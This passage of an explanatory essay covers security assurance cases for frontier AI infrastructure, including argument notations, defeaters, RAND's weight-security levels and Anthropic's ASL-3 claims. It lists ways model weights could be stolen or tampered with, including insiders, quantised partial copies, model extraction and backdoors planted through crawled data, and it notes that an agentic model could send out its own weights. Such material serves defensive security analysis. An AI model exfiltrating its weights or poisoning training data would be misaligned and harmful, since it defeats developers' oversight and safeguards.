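# Assurance cases for the security of AI training and serving infrastructure

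## What an assurance case is and what it must cover in AI infrastructure

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. Engineers have long written assurance cases for the safety of reactors, railways and aircraft, usually calling them "safety cases". An assurance case for security is called a "security case". The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will do what it is meant to do in a specified use and setting.

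For companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, a security case covers the training and serving infrastructure: the chips, hosts, networks, storage, software, buildings and staff that train a model and answer requests with it. The most important thing to protect is the file containing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In a security case, the developer tries to explain, in a form others can check, why no attacker will copy the weights or tamper with the original.

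### From training data to a served answer

A hypothetical developer is building a model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each, or 1 terabyte in all. It starts by gathering data. Crawlers collect web pages, lawyers license archives, and engineers filter the result and keep it in bulk storage. An attacker who can write to that storage, or who merely publishes pages that the crawlers collect, can try to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears.

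Training runs on thousands of accelerator chips, connected by a fast internal network and assigned work by a scheduler. Much of the software on these machines comes from outside the company, including drivers, firmware and open-source libraries. The cluster periodically writes a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume after a fault. A checkpoint usually holds the optimiser's working values as well as the weights, so it can be several times larger than the finished model, and a long run leaves many of them behind. Late checkpoints are worth stealing, and an attacker can alter the model by changing any checkpoint, since the change carries forward into everything the developer trains from it. An attacker who only wants to stop the run can delete the checkpoints, or cut the power or the cooling.

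Researchers then refine the model with worked examples and graded answers, test it, and make more copies of it as they go. Many people have a legitimate reason to access the weights at this stage.

To serve a model, the developer copies the finished weights to clusters in several places, sometimes in another company's data centres. A user's request arrives over the internet, passes an access check and often a misuse filter, and reaches hosts that hold the weights in chip memory. Encryption can protect the weights in storage, but the chips can only compute with decrypted weights, so every serving host holds a copy that a thief could use. The system returns the answer to the user and keeps a log of the exchange. The developer can't offer the product without letting strangers reach this part of the system. A model working as an agent may also run code and open connections from inside it.

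### What there is to protect

Security engineers classify losses as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An asset is confidential if only authorised people and programs can read it, has integrity if nobody can change it without authorisation, and is available if authorised users can access it whenever they need it. All three properties apply to at least four of a developer's assets.

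| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An outsider obtains a usable copy | Someone edits or swaps a checkpoint, or plants a backdoor | An attack destroys the good checkpoints or stops the serving clusters |
| Research insights (designs, training recipes, results) | A rival learns the method | Someone falsifies results on which researchers then build | Staff lose the records they need to repeat a run |
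| Training inputs (data, code, human ratings) | Private or licensed data leaks | Poisoned documents or altered code enter the run | Loss of storage halts training |
| User data (requests, answers, files) | An outsider reads customers' exchanges | Someone changes a request or answer on its way | Customers lose stored work |

The same defences will not work for all of these. A terabyte of weights takes more than two hours to send at a steady gigabit per second, whereas the recipe that produced them might fit on a few pages, or in the memory of an engineer who changes employers. The three properties can also conflict. Storing another copy of the weights in another region improves availability but gives a thief another place to try. The claim "the infrastructure is secure" is therefore too vague to check, and the developer has to name an asset, a property and an attacker. CASCADE, a method that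 Mohamad and colleagues developed for building security cases in the car industry, also starts from assets (Mohamad, 2023, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*).

### The parts of a case and how engineers draw them

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Adelard, the British firm that developed one of the two common notations, gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example on its page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Evidence is a record of something observed, measured or proved. The argument is the explanation of why that evidence, if sound, establishes the claim. Authors can easily leave out the argument without noticing. For example, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a safety case template for frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks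 is supported directly by evidence, with no argument connecting them.

Most assurance cases have many layers. Sub-claims support the top claim, further sub-claims support those, and evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. The context defines the terms used in the case and specifies the system and period the case covers. Assumptions are statements that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in the argument.

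Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how practical arguments work. In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning that leads from sub-goals to their parent, and a circle holds a "solution", a reference to an item of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own shapes. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of". No chain of arrows may return to where it began, because a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

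Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) serves the same purpose with three main kinds of node. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend building CAE trees from five standard blocks. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, substitution moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about an equivalent thing, concretion replaces a vague term with a precise one, calculation derives a value from other values, and evidence incorporation ties a claim to a test result or other record. They argue that "doubts have nowhere to hide" in a deductive step, so they also recommend making each step deductive where possible, meaning that true sub-claims guarantee a true parent claim instead of only making it likely.

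### From reactors to road vehicles

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins attributes its spread to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before that, assurance in such industries had largely meant following design rules. Critics thought this approach gave developers too little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Bloomfield and Rushby write that from the 1970s onward a safety case had to contain an explicit argument, and that engineers began to give the argument a formal structure in the 1990s.

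This also distinguishes an assurance case from a compliance checklist. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the developer encrypts its drives, while the writer of a case has to explain why the encryption stops a particular attacker, which soon means explaining where the keys are. Buhl and colleagues say a case must claim an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and that it is not sufficient to show that its design follows a standard or that its testers used the best techniques. Checklists are still useful because they take little work, let an outsider compare two companies, and show omissions that fluent writing cannot hide. A completed checklist can also serve as evidence inside a case.

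Security engineers began using assurance cases later than safety engineers did. CESG, then the British government's technical authority for information security, commissioned a report on security cases from the University of York, published as *Security Assurance Cases* (2011). Meanwhile, safety engineers were finding that their own cases had to account for attackers. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examined how security affects an existing safety case and cited the increasingly common view that an insecure system is not safe. But in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) found only guidance and some promising experiments, and no wide use.

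In the car industry, ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, requires an argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle or component is acceptably secure. Mohamad counted thirteen regulations, standards and guides across the major car markets that require security cases or suggest their use, some only implicitly. Mohamad also found that published methods mostly had no way to check a case's quality, and that companies tended to leave security evidence to individual teams, with no framework across the organisation.

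### When the cause of failure is an adversary

Safety engineers can often state a target as a frequency, because physical failures such as valve corrosion happen at rates they can measure, and publishing those rates doesn't change them. In their sketch of a case for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. There is no comparable figure for theft by a determined group. Attackers choose their victim and their moment, and they try another method when one fails, so a quiet year may mean only that nobody capable has tried yet. Security cases therefore make a conditional claim, stating how strong an attacker the system withstands, for example on the research organisation RAND's scale of security levels for model weights, which runs from SL1 to SL5.

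Redundancy also needs more care. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred times and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in ten thousand times, but an attacker with a stolen administrator's password may get through both. Evidence also ages differently, because a newly published flaw in a common library can undermine last month's test result even if nobody has touched the system. A good security case also shows where the developer is least sure, so few outsiders can safely read it. This makes independent review harder to arrange than for a bridge or a pump.

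Alexander and colleagues judged that the differences between safety and security affect how one writes an assurance case but do not appear insurmountable. That seems right for the form of the argument, but it is less clear that security has any counterpart to the confidence safety engineers get from long operating records.

### A worked claim

Suppose the developer's top claim is that no attacker of the stated strength will obtain a full copy of the 1-terabyte model from cluster A within 12 months. The developer would need a separate top claim about alteration of the model.

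Several terms in that sentence must be defined before anyone can test it. "Stated strength" might mean a criminal group of ten skilled people with a million dollars, able to bribe one employee. "Cluster A" means a list of rooms and racks, excluding the backup site and every other serving cluster. "Full copy" is easy to define too narrowly. By rounding each weight from sixteen bits to four, an attacker can shrink the model to 250 gigabytes and often keep most of its capabilities. If the definition excludes such a copy, the claim can be true even when an attacker has stolen a capable model.

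The developer then splits the claim by the route that the weights would take.

- **Network:** an outsider breaks in remotely and sends the weights out over the cluster's connections.
- **Insider:** somebody with legitimate access copies them.
- **Physical access:** somebody carries away hardware that holds them.
- **Supply chain:** a supplier's chip, firmware or software contains a hidden way out.
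- **The model itself:** users reconstruct the weights through its answers, or the model, acting as an agent, sends them out.

The step from the sub-claims to the top claim does not yet hold. For a decomposition to be deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby require that the list be complete and that the claim distribute over its members. This claim does not distribute, because an attacker could take 125 gigabytes through the network and another 125 through an insider, and end up with a working compressed model without getting a full copy through any single route. One repair is to cap the loss through each route. If each of the five sub-claims sets the cap at 40 gigabytes, the total loss is at most 200, which is below the 250 that the attacker needs. Completeness needs its own supporting claim, with evidence, and a rule for mixed attacks, such as an insider opening a network port for an outsider.

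When every component of a case must hold, each one needs more confidence than the overall claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a case about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. By the same method, the five routes need about 99% each, and each route rests on further claims that need more. The calculation assumes that the components are independent, which does not hold against an adversary who looks for the weakest one. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get credible numbers, though they thought that trying to estimate them improved the case.

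Take physical access down to the evidence. The claim is that nobody of the stated strength removes more than 40 gigabytes of readable weights on hardware. The developer's argument is that a stolen drive is useless without its key, and it has three parts:

1. Every drive that holds weights encrypts all its contents. Evidence: outside testers picked 200 of the 2,000 drives on the asset register at random, attached them to their own machine and could read nothing.
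2. The keys stay in a tamper-resistant module in a separate locked room. Evidence: the module's configuration and the room's access log.
3. The asset register lists every drive in the cluster that can hold weights. Evidence: a quarterly check of the register against the company's purchases of storage.

How much is the drive test worth? Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. One measure that they describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

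(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for counter-evidence. If all the drives encrypt their contents, the testers should find nothing readable. If one registered drive in twenty left its contents unencrypted, a random sample of 200 would miss all such drives less than once in ten thousand times. The measure is therefore just under 1, so finding nothing readable in the sample is very good evidence.

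The defeater concerns the small drives that came built into the serving hosts. The serving software caches the weights there so that a host can restart quickly. Nobody turned on encryption for these drives. They are also missing from the register, because the company bought them as parts of servers and the quarterly check only covers purchases of storage. The test of 200 drives would have had the same result whether or not the host drives were readable, so it is no evidence about them. A technician who sends a faulty host back for repair could hand over a usable model.

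*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) summarises *eliminative argumentation*, which distinguishes three kinds of defeater. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust evidence, such as the gap in the purchase check. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false. If a tester could read even one host drive, that would rebut the first part outright. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference, such as the objection that encrypting drives does not protect the memory of a host that is still running when a thief reaches it. Bloomfield and Rushby also apply "undercutting" to evidence that is too weak for its claim.

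Bloomfield and Rushby require an answer to every defeater. Either closer analysis shows that the doubt is unfounded, or the developer changes the system or the case. Here the developer would have to encrypt the host drives or stop the caching, rebuild the register by walking along the racks, and repeat the drive test with host drives in the sample. Some doubts will remain, such as the chance that next year's servers reintroduce the cache. Bloomfield and Rushby accept these if the author has examined them and made a conscious decision about them.

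Such decisions are easy to lose track of. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) derives sixteen criteria for recording a defeater from a review of 46 papers. They include who found the defeater and how, which component and version it affects, what risk remains after the fix, and what event should reopen it. For the host drives, that event would be the arrival of any new server model.

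### Whether authors look only for support

Nothing in the three-part argument required its author to look for the host drives. This is the oldest serious complaint about assurance cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, set out a critique in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other papers. As Hawkins summarises the concern, people who presume a system is safe tend to collect evidence that agrees and overlook the rest. The problem gets worse when they write the case after the design has settled, when the pressure is to show that the system is safe, or when they treat the case as paperwork.

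All of this happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" whose failings included prior assumptions of safety, and recalled the review's proposal to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

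Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases. They dismiss some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end, but they count confirmation bias among the credible ones. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

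The usual response is to make searching for faults part of developing the case. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to look for defeaters as systematically as safety engineers look for hazards, and suggest writing a countercase, a full assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. In Hawkins's method, the author looks for challenges to each layer of the argument before starting the next, and an independent reviewer examines the result, possibly several times during development. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can see their own blind spots, and recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

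The reply is sensible, but Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases of any kind work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Listing defeaters can itself become paperwork, since an author under a deadline can list ten easy doubts and answer them all. Gohar and colleagues warn that if nobody records how a team found and resolved its defeaters, the team can game an audit and project false confidence. Outside reviewers are a better safeguard, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that they typically review a case only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Security reviewers also need unusual access. In the example, a reviewer would need permission to open a server to find the host drives. With only the diagram and the asset register, the reviewer would probably have passed the physical branch, because all its documents agree with each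 other.

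## RAND's security levels and the argument from attacks to controls

The hypothetical developer has to specify how strong an attacker it means, and which routes that attacker might take, before it can defend its top claim. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) offered a common answer to both questions, and developers now refer to its scale in their own safety policies. The study deals only with people stealing, copying or imitating weights. It covers one of the twelve kinds of loss in the table of assets above, the loss of confidentiality of the weights, and leaves out poisoned data and sabotage.

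### Five classes of attacker

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two experts on insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined each security level as the protection a system needs against the class with the same number.

| Class | Who it includes | What the matching level promises |
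|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 "can likely thwart" them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 "can likely thwart most" of them |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 "can likely thwart" them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: up to about 100 people, a year and $10 million | SL4 "can likely thwart most" of them |
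| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: up to about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

The developer in the example worries about a criminal group that can bribe an employee. Such a group belongs in OC3, so the developer's target is SL3. OC3 includes attackers as different as a resentful researcher and a foreign hacking gang, which RAND put together because defending against either takes a similar investment.

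The assurance is weakest at SL5, the top of the scale. A company at SL3 claims that it will probably stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, while a company at SL5 claims only that someone could plausibly say the same about the attackers at that level.

### Thirty-eight attacks and their scores

The next step was to list the ways of reaching the weights, which the authors call "attack vectors". They found 38, in nine categories:

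- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- the supply chain
- recruiting or coercing people

The list of attack vectors ranges from password guessing to a military takeover of the building. A vector qualified if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret.

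The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). For example, RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software that a company runs, while a leading state has more than an 80% chance. The table shows this vector and three others.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
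|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the machine-learning software | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Model extraction (reconstructing weights from answers) | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

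Each figure is the chance that a single operation succeeds against an ordinary technology company with roughly SL1 protection. Success means real progress towards the weights, though other barriers may remain. The forgotten host drives in the developer's cluster are an example of the second row.

A security measure first appears at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack vector that the measure addresses. Treating a score of 1 as safe to ignore is lenient. If five independent operations each had a 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time.

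RAND and its experts then adjusted the lists and added redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL1 is mostly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly. SL2 applies good practice everywhere and keeps weights off laptops. SL3 reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights, SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware, and SL5 puts the weights on an isolated network. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable. Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has set out draft requirements for it, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has proposed buildings to meet it.

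### From a benchmark to 262 controls

The 2024 lists are short phrases such as "placement of effective honeypots", meaning decoy systems that reveal an intruder. An auditor would have trouble deciding whether a company had done that. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is more concrete, with 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. They are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors. Companies are meant to put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months, which requires about five a week even at the slower pace.

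In the earlier study's 2024 scores, 29 of the 38 vectors are above 1 for OC3, not 31, so the list, the scores or the cut-off must have changed since then. A developer who writes "we meet SL3" therefore needs to say which version it means.

### Protecting what researchers know

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These are worth stealing because such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The study lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker.

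An insight can leak through a conference talk or a glance at a screen, and participants in the study rated routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly involve ordinary good practice. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may have to vet its staff to government standards and restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to, which would change their workplace.

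The insight levels build on the weight levels, because a thief who has the weights can learn something about how the company made them. A company might still reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

The developer's argument about weights relied on a cap of 40 gigabytes per route. Such a cap can't protect a training recipe that is only a few pages long, and no monitoring equipment at the site can show that an engineer hasn't described the recipe to someone elsewhere. A case for insights therefore has to rely on staff training, vetting and the small number of people who know the whole recipe. These make a leak less likely but don't show that none has occurred.

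### The method as an assurance case

RAND's security levels convert easily into an assurance case, though RAND did not write them as one. The top claim is that no attacker in OC3 will obtain the weights within 12 months. The strategy is to argue one attack vector at a time. This takes 31 sub-claims, each stating that the controls against one vector are good enough, and one more claim that the 31 are all the vectors that matter. The evidence consists of records that the controls exist and expert judgement that they work.

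The completeness claim is hard to support because RAND assumes that there are other vectors security experts do not yet know. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of never become public. Other gaps are visible without classified information. None of the 38 vectors in the 2024 list has the model itself as the attacker, although the worked claim includes that route. Scoring each vector separately also provides little evidence about an attacker who combines several.

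Layered defenses are the best available answer to the problem that the list of attacks may be incomplete. A second barrier may stop an attack that nobody listed, provided that the barrier does not depend on how the attacker got past the first. The assurance case can then rely on the claim that the layers fail independently, which engineers can at least investigate, instead of the unsupportable claim that the list is complete.

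Showing that each control stops its vector is harder than the number 262 suggests. The experts scored attacks on a company with SL1 protection, before the SL3 controls were added. The case needs the chance that an attack still succeeds with those controls in place, which the 2024 table does not give. Experience elsewhere suggests that this chance can be large. *Center for Internet Security white paper matches controls to cyber attack techniques* (Mitchell, 2020) reports the Center's finding that its own widely used controls mitigate about 83% of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, leaving attackers the other 17% to choose from.

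Distillation, training a new model on the answers of a better one, is a good test of the argument from attacks to controls. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 includes a limit on how many requests a user can make with the same credentials. Yet RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives that make distillation attractive. The developer can avoid the problem by defining "copy" to exclude imitations, as its worked claim does, but that makes the claim narrower than RAND's subject, which includes mimicry.

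The remaining evidence is the expert estimates, which RAND gathered more carefully than in a simple poll. It circulated draft scores, held workshops and discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted. But most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and the published scores are a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts agreed well on ordinary hacking and on the weaker attackers, but poorly on spying, physical intrusion and the strongest states, where a developer has the least evidence of its own. They mostly agreed that they were very unsure about attacks specific to AI.

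The scores also describe 2024, when the experts gave OC3 a 20–40% chance of having a large supply of zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The scores for this row are almost certainly too low now. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious zero-days across some 50 partner organisations. Defenders got to use it first, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) cites a Google report from May 2026 that criminals were preparing a mass attack with a zero-day they had very probably developed with AI.

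Expert estimates are therefore reasonable evidence about which attacks to address first, but poor evidence that a protected system's remaining risk is below any particular figure.

### What 31 small risks add up to

Suppose that each of the 31 vectors leaves a 2% chance, over the 12 months of the claim, that an attacker gets the weights with that vector's help in spite of the controls. If the vectors are independent, the chance of at least one success is

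1 − (1 − 0.02)³¹ ≈ 0.47

So a developer who is 98% sure about every single vector should be only 53% sure of its top claim. To hold the total to 5%, it needs

1 − 0.95^(1/31) ≈ 0.0017

on each vector, which is 0.17%, or about one chance in 600. The 2% and the 5% are illustrative, not RAND's figures, and real vectors would not all carry the same risk. One stubborn vector at 1% would leave the other 30 about 0.13% each.

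Vectors are not independent in practice, since an attacker who is good at one is often good at another. With a 2% risk from each of 31 vectors, the total would be 2% if every attacker who could succeed through one vector could succeed through all of them, and 62% (31 × 2%) if no two successes ever coincided. Dependence matters a great deal at 2% per vector, but much less once the individual risks are small. The total can never exceed the sum of the individual risks, so a developer that gets every vector down to 0.16% keeps the total under 5% whatever the dependence. That target is only slightly stricter than the one it would need if it assumed independence, so it can leave the assumption out of its case.

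The 5% total must also cover attacks that are missing from the list. If the developer sets aside 3% for those, the 31 known vectors must share the remaining 2%, or about 0.06% each.

Dependence between the layers that guard a single vector is much more dangerous. With two independent layers, as at SL3, each can fail about 4% of the time and the pair will still meet the 0.17% target. With eight, as at SL5, each could fail 45% of the time. But if one stolen password opens both layers in 1% of attacks, the risk from that vector cannot fall below 1%, which is six times the target.

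Testing alone is not a practical way to supply the missing evidence. To show with 95% confidence that one vector's risk is below 0.17%, a team of hired attackers would have to make about 1,800 realistic, determined and independent attempts and fail every time. Covering all 31 vectors would take about 56,000 attempts, which no company will do. To show a risk this low, the developer needs an argument from design, such as showing that a connection is physically too slow to carry the weights, with testing as supporting evidence.

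### What would stop a leading state

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed on fundamentals at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that only a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, but others called restricting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. The disagreement has practical consequences because, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), security assessments place Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3.

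The experts found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which provide most of the protection, and this disagreement weakens the argument more than the previous one. A developer that has implemented 250 of the 262 controls therefore has no good way to estimate how much protection it lacks. The missing 12 might be trivial, or one of them might be the register of hardware that would have revealed the host drives.

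RAND describes its 2024 benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. This leaves "SL3" with two meanings. It can mean the outcome, that the system will probably stop OC3, or the list of measures that experts expect to produce that outcome. Google DeepMind uses the first meaning. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its framework adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures. An assurance case needs the outcome as its claim, the measures as evidence, and an argument that those measures would produce the outcome, which a checklist alone does not provide.

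### The public record of weight theft

An insurer or a regulator has very few losses to count here, though in most fields such a count could settle some of these questions. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although companies had suffered other breaches.

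Those breaches show that ordinary mistakes happen at frontier developers too. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The reported contents did not include model weights. The cause falls under incorrect configuration, a vector on the 2024 list that the experts thought even an amateur had a 20–40% chance of exploiting.

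How much the lack of known thefts should reassure anyone depends on who the thief would be. Suppose that a state would keep a theft secret four times in five. A record with no known thefts is then certain if no theft happened and 80% likely if one did, so the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure from the worked claim is (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8), or 0.11, which is almost no support. A criminal group that wanted a ransom would find it harder to keep a theft secret. If it did so only one time in five, the measure would be 0.67. On those assumptions, the developer can cite the lack of known thefts as modest support for a claim about criminals but should not cite it in a claim about states.

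## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their security

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also distinguishes criminals from states when it writes about the theft of model weights. It claims to protect its strongest models against most attackers and names the exceptions. It has restated this claim in four documents since May 2025, which show how the claim changed as the models improved and the company found its own mistakes.

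Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest account of the company's security measures. The company's later *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its February 2026 *Risk Report* each have an appendix on the security of model weights. Anthropic published a second *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026. All four documents rely on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protection from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

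### The claim of May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed these protections. Filters around the model block help with biological weapons, but a thief with the weights can run the model without them. Anthropic's argument about weapons therefore depends on its argument that the weights are protected from theft.

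The top claim is that Anthropic is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. Three groups are out of scope:

- states that target Anthropic specifically
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
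- "sophisticated insiders"

A "sophisticated" insider is anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Everyone else on the staff is a "basic" insider. The hypothetical developer worries about criminals who can bribe one employee, and the ASL-3 claim would not cover those criminals if they bribed a sophisticated insider. RAND's OC3 includes disgruntled employees without this exception, so ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than SL3 does. Critics complained that Anthropic had weakened the security requirement just before it had to meet it.

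Anthropic did not write the document as an assurance case, but its contents fit into one with four sub-claims:

1. The attackers in scope are the ones who matter, because the others would gain little from the model.
2. Six attack vectors cover the ways in which those attackers could reach the weights.
3. The controls are strong enough against each vector.
4. The controls are in place and working, both at Anthropic and at the partner companies that host its models.

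For the first, the policy left out states on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for a model whose main danger is that it helps beginners. But a state that stole the weights could pass them to a weaker group or lose them to another thief. The reason also no longer holds once a model becomes useful to experts.

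The six vectors are employees' devices, the supply chain, physical attacks, cloud-hosted systems, privilege escalation (gaining more access than one was given) and the removal of the data itself. Anthropic drew up the list with standard methods, asked outside partners to check its coverage, and used simulated attacks to look for omissions. Six broad headings are easier to defend as complete than RAND's 38 narrow ones, but specific attacks within a broad heading can still be missed. Anthropic's examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and the coercion of employees, and do not include opening a server in a data centre.

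To support the third sub-claim, Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls and describes four in some detail. Staff laptops run only approved software, which blocks simpler malware. An employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Changes to important code need extra review and a cryptographic signature. "Preliminary" limits on outgoing data are meant to make it hard to copy the weights out unnoticed. Anthropic argues for these four controls by connecting each to an attack and explaining how it hinders that attack. Its summary table, however, matches measures to the requirements of Anthropic's own policy, such as "audits" and "existing guidance", rather than to the six vectors. A reader can use the table to check that the company did what its policy required, but not whether the measures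 protect well enough against every vector.

The evidence for the fourth sub-claim is weak. Anthropic reports that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, when the policy had anticipated 5–10%. It holds four security and management certifications. Outside auditors examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic does not list. Anthropic also hires penetration testers, but does not report what they attempted or how far they got. A company might well have the same share of security staff and the same certificates even if a criminal gang could steal its weights, so these facts score close to 0 on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure. A report that a skilled team had tried for three months to reach the weights and failed would score much higher.

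Anthropic also listed unfinished work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". So some controls had exceptions in May 2025, but an outsider can't tell whether two-party approval was one of those controls.

### Who counts as an insider at a cloud company

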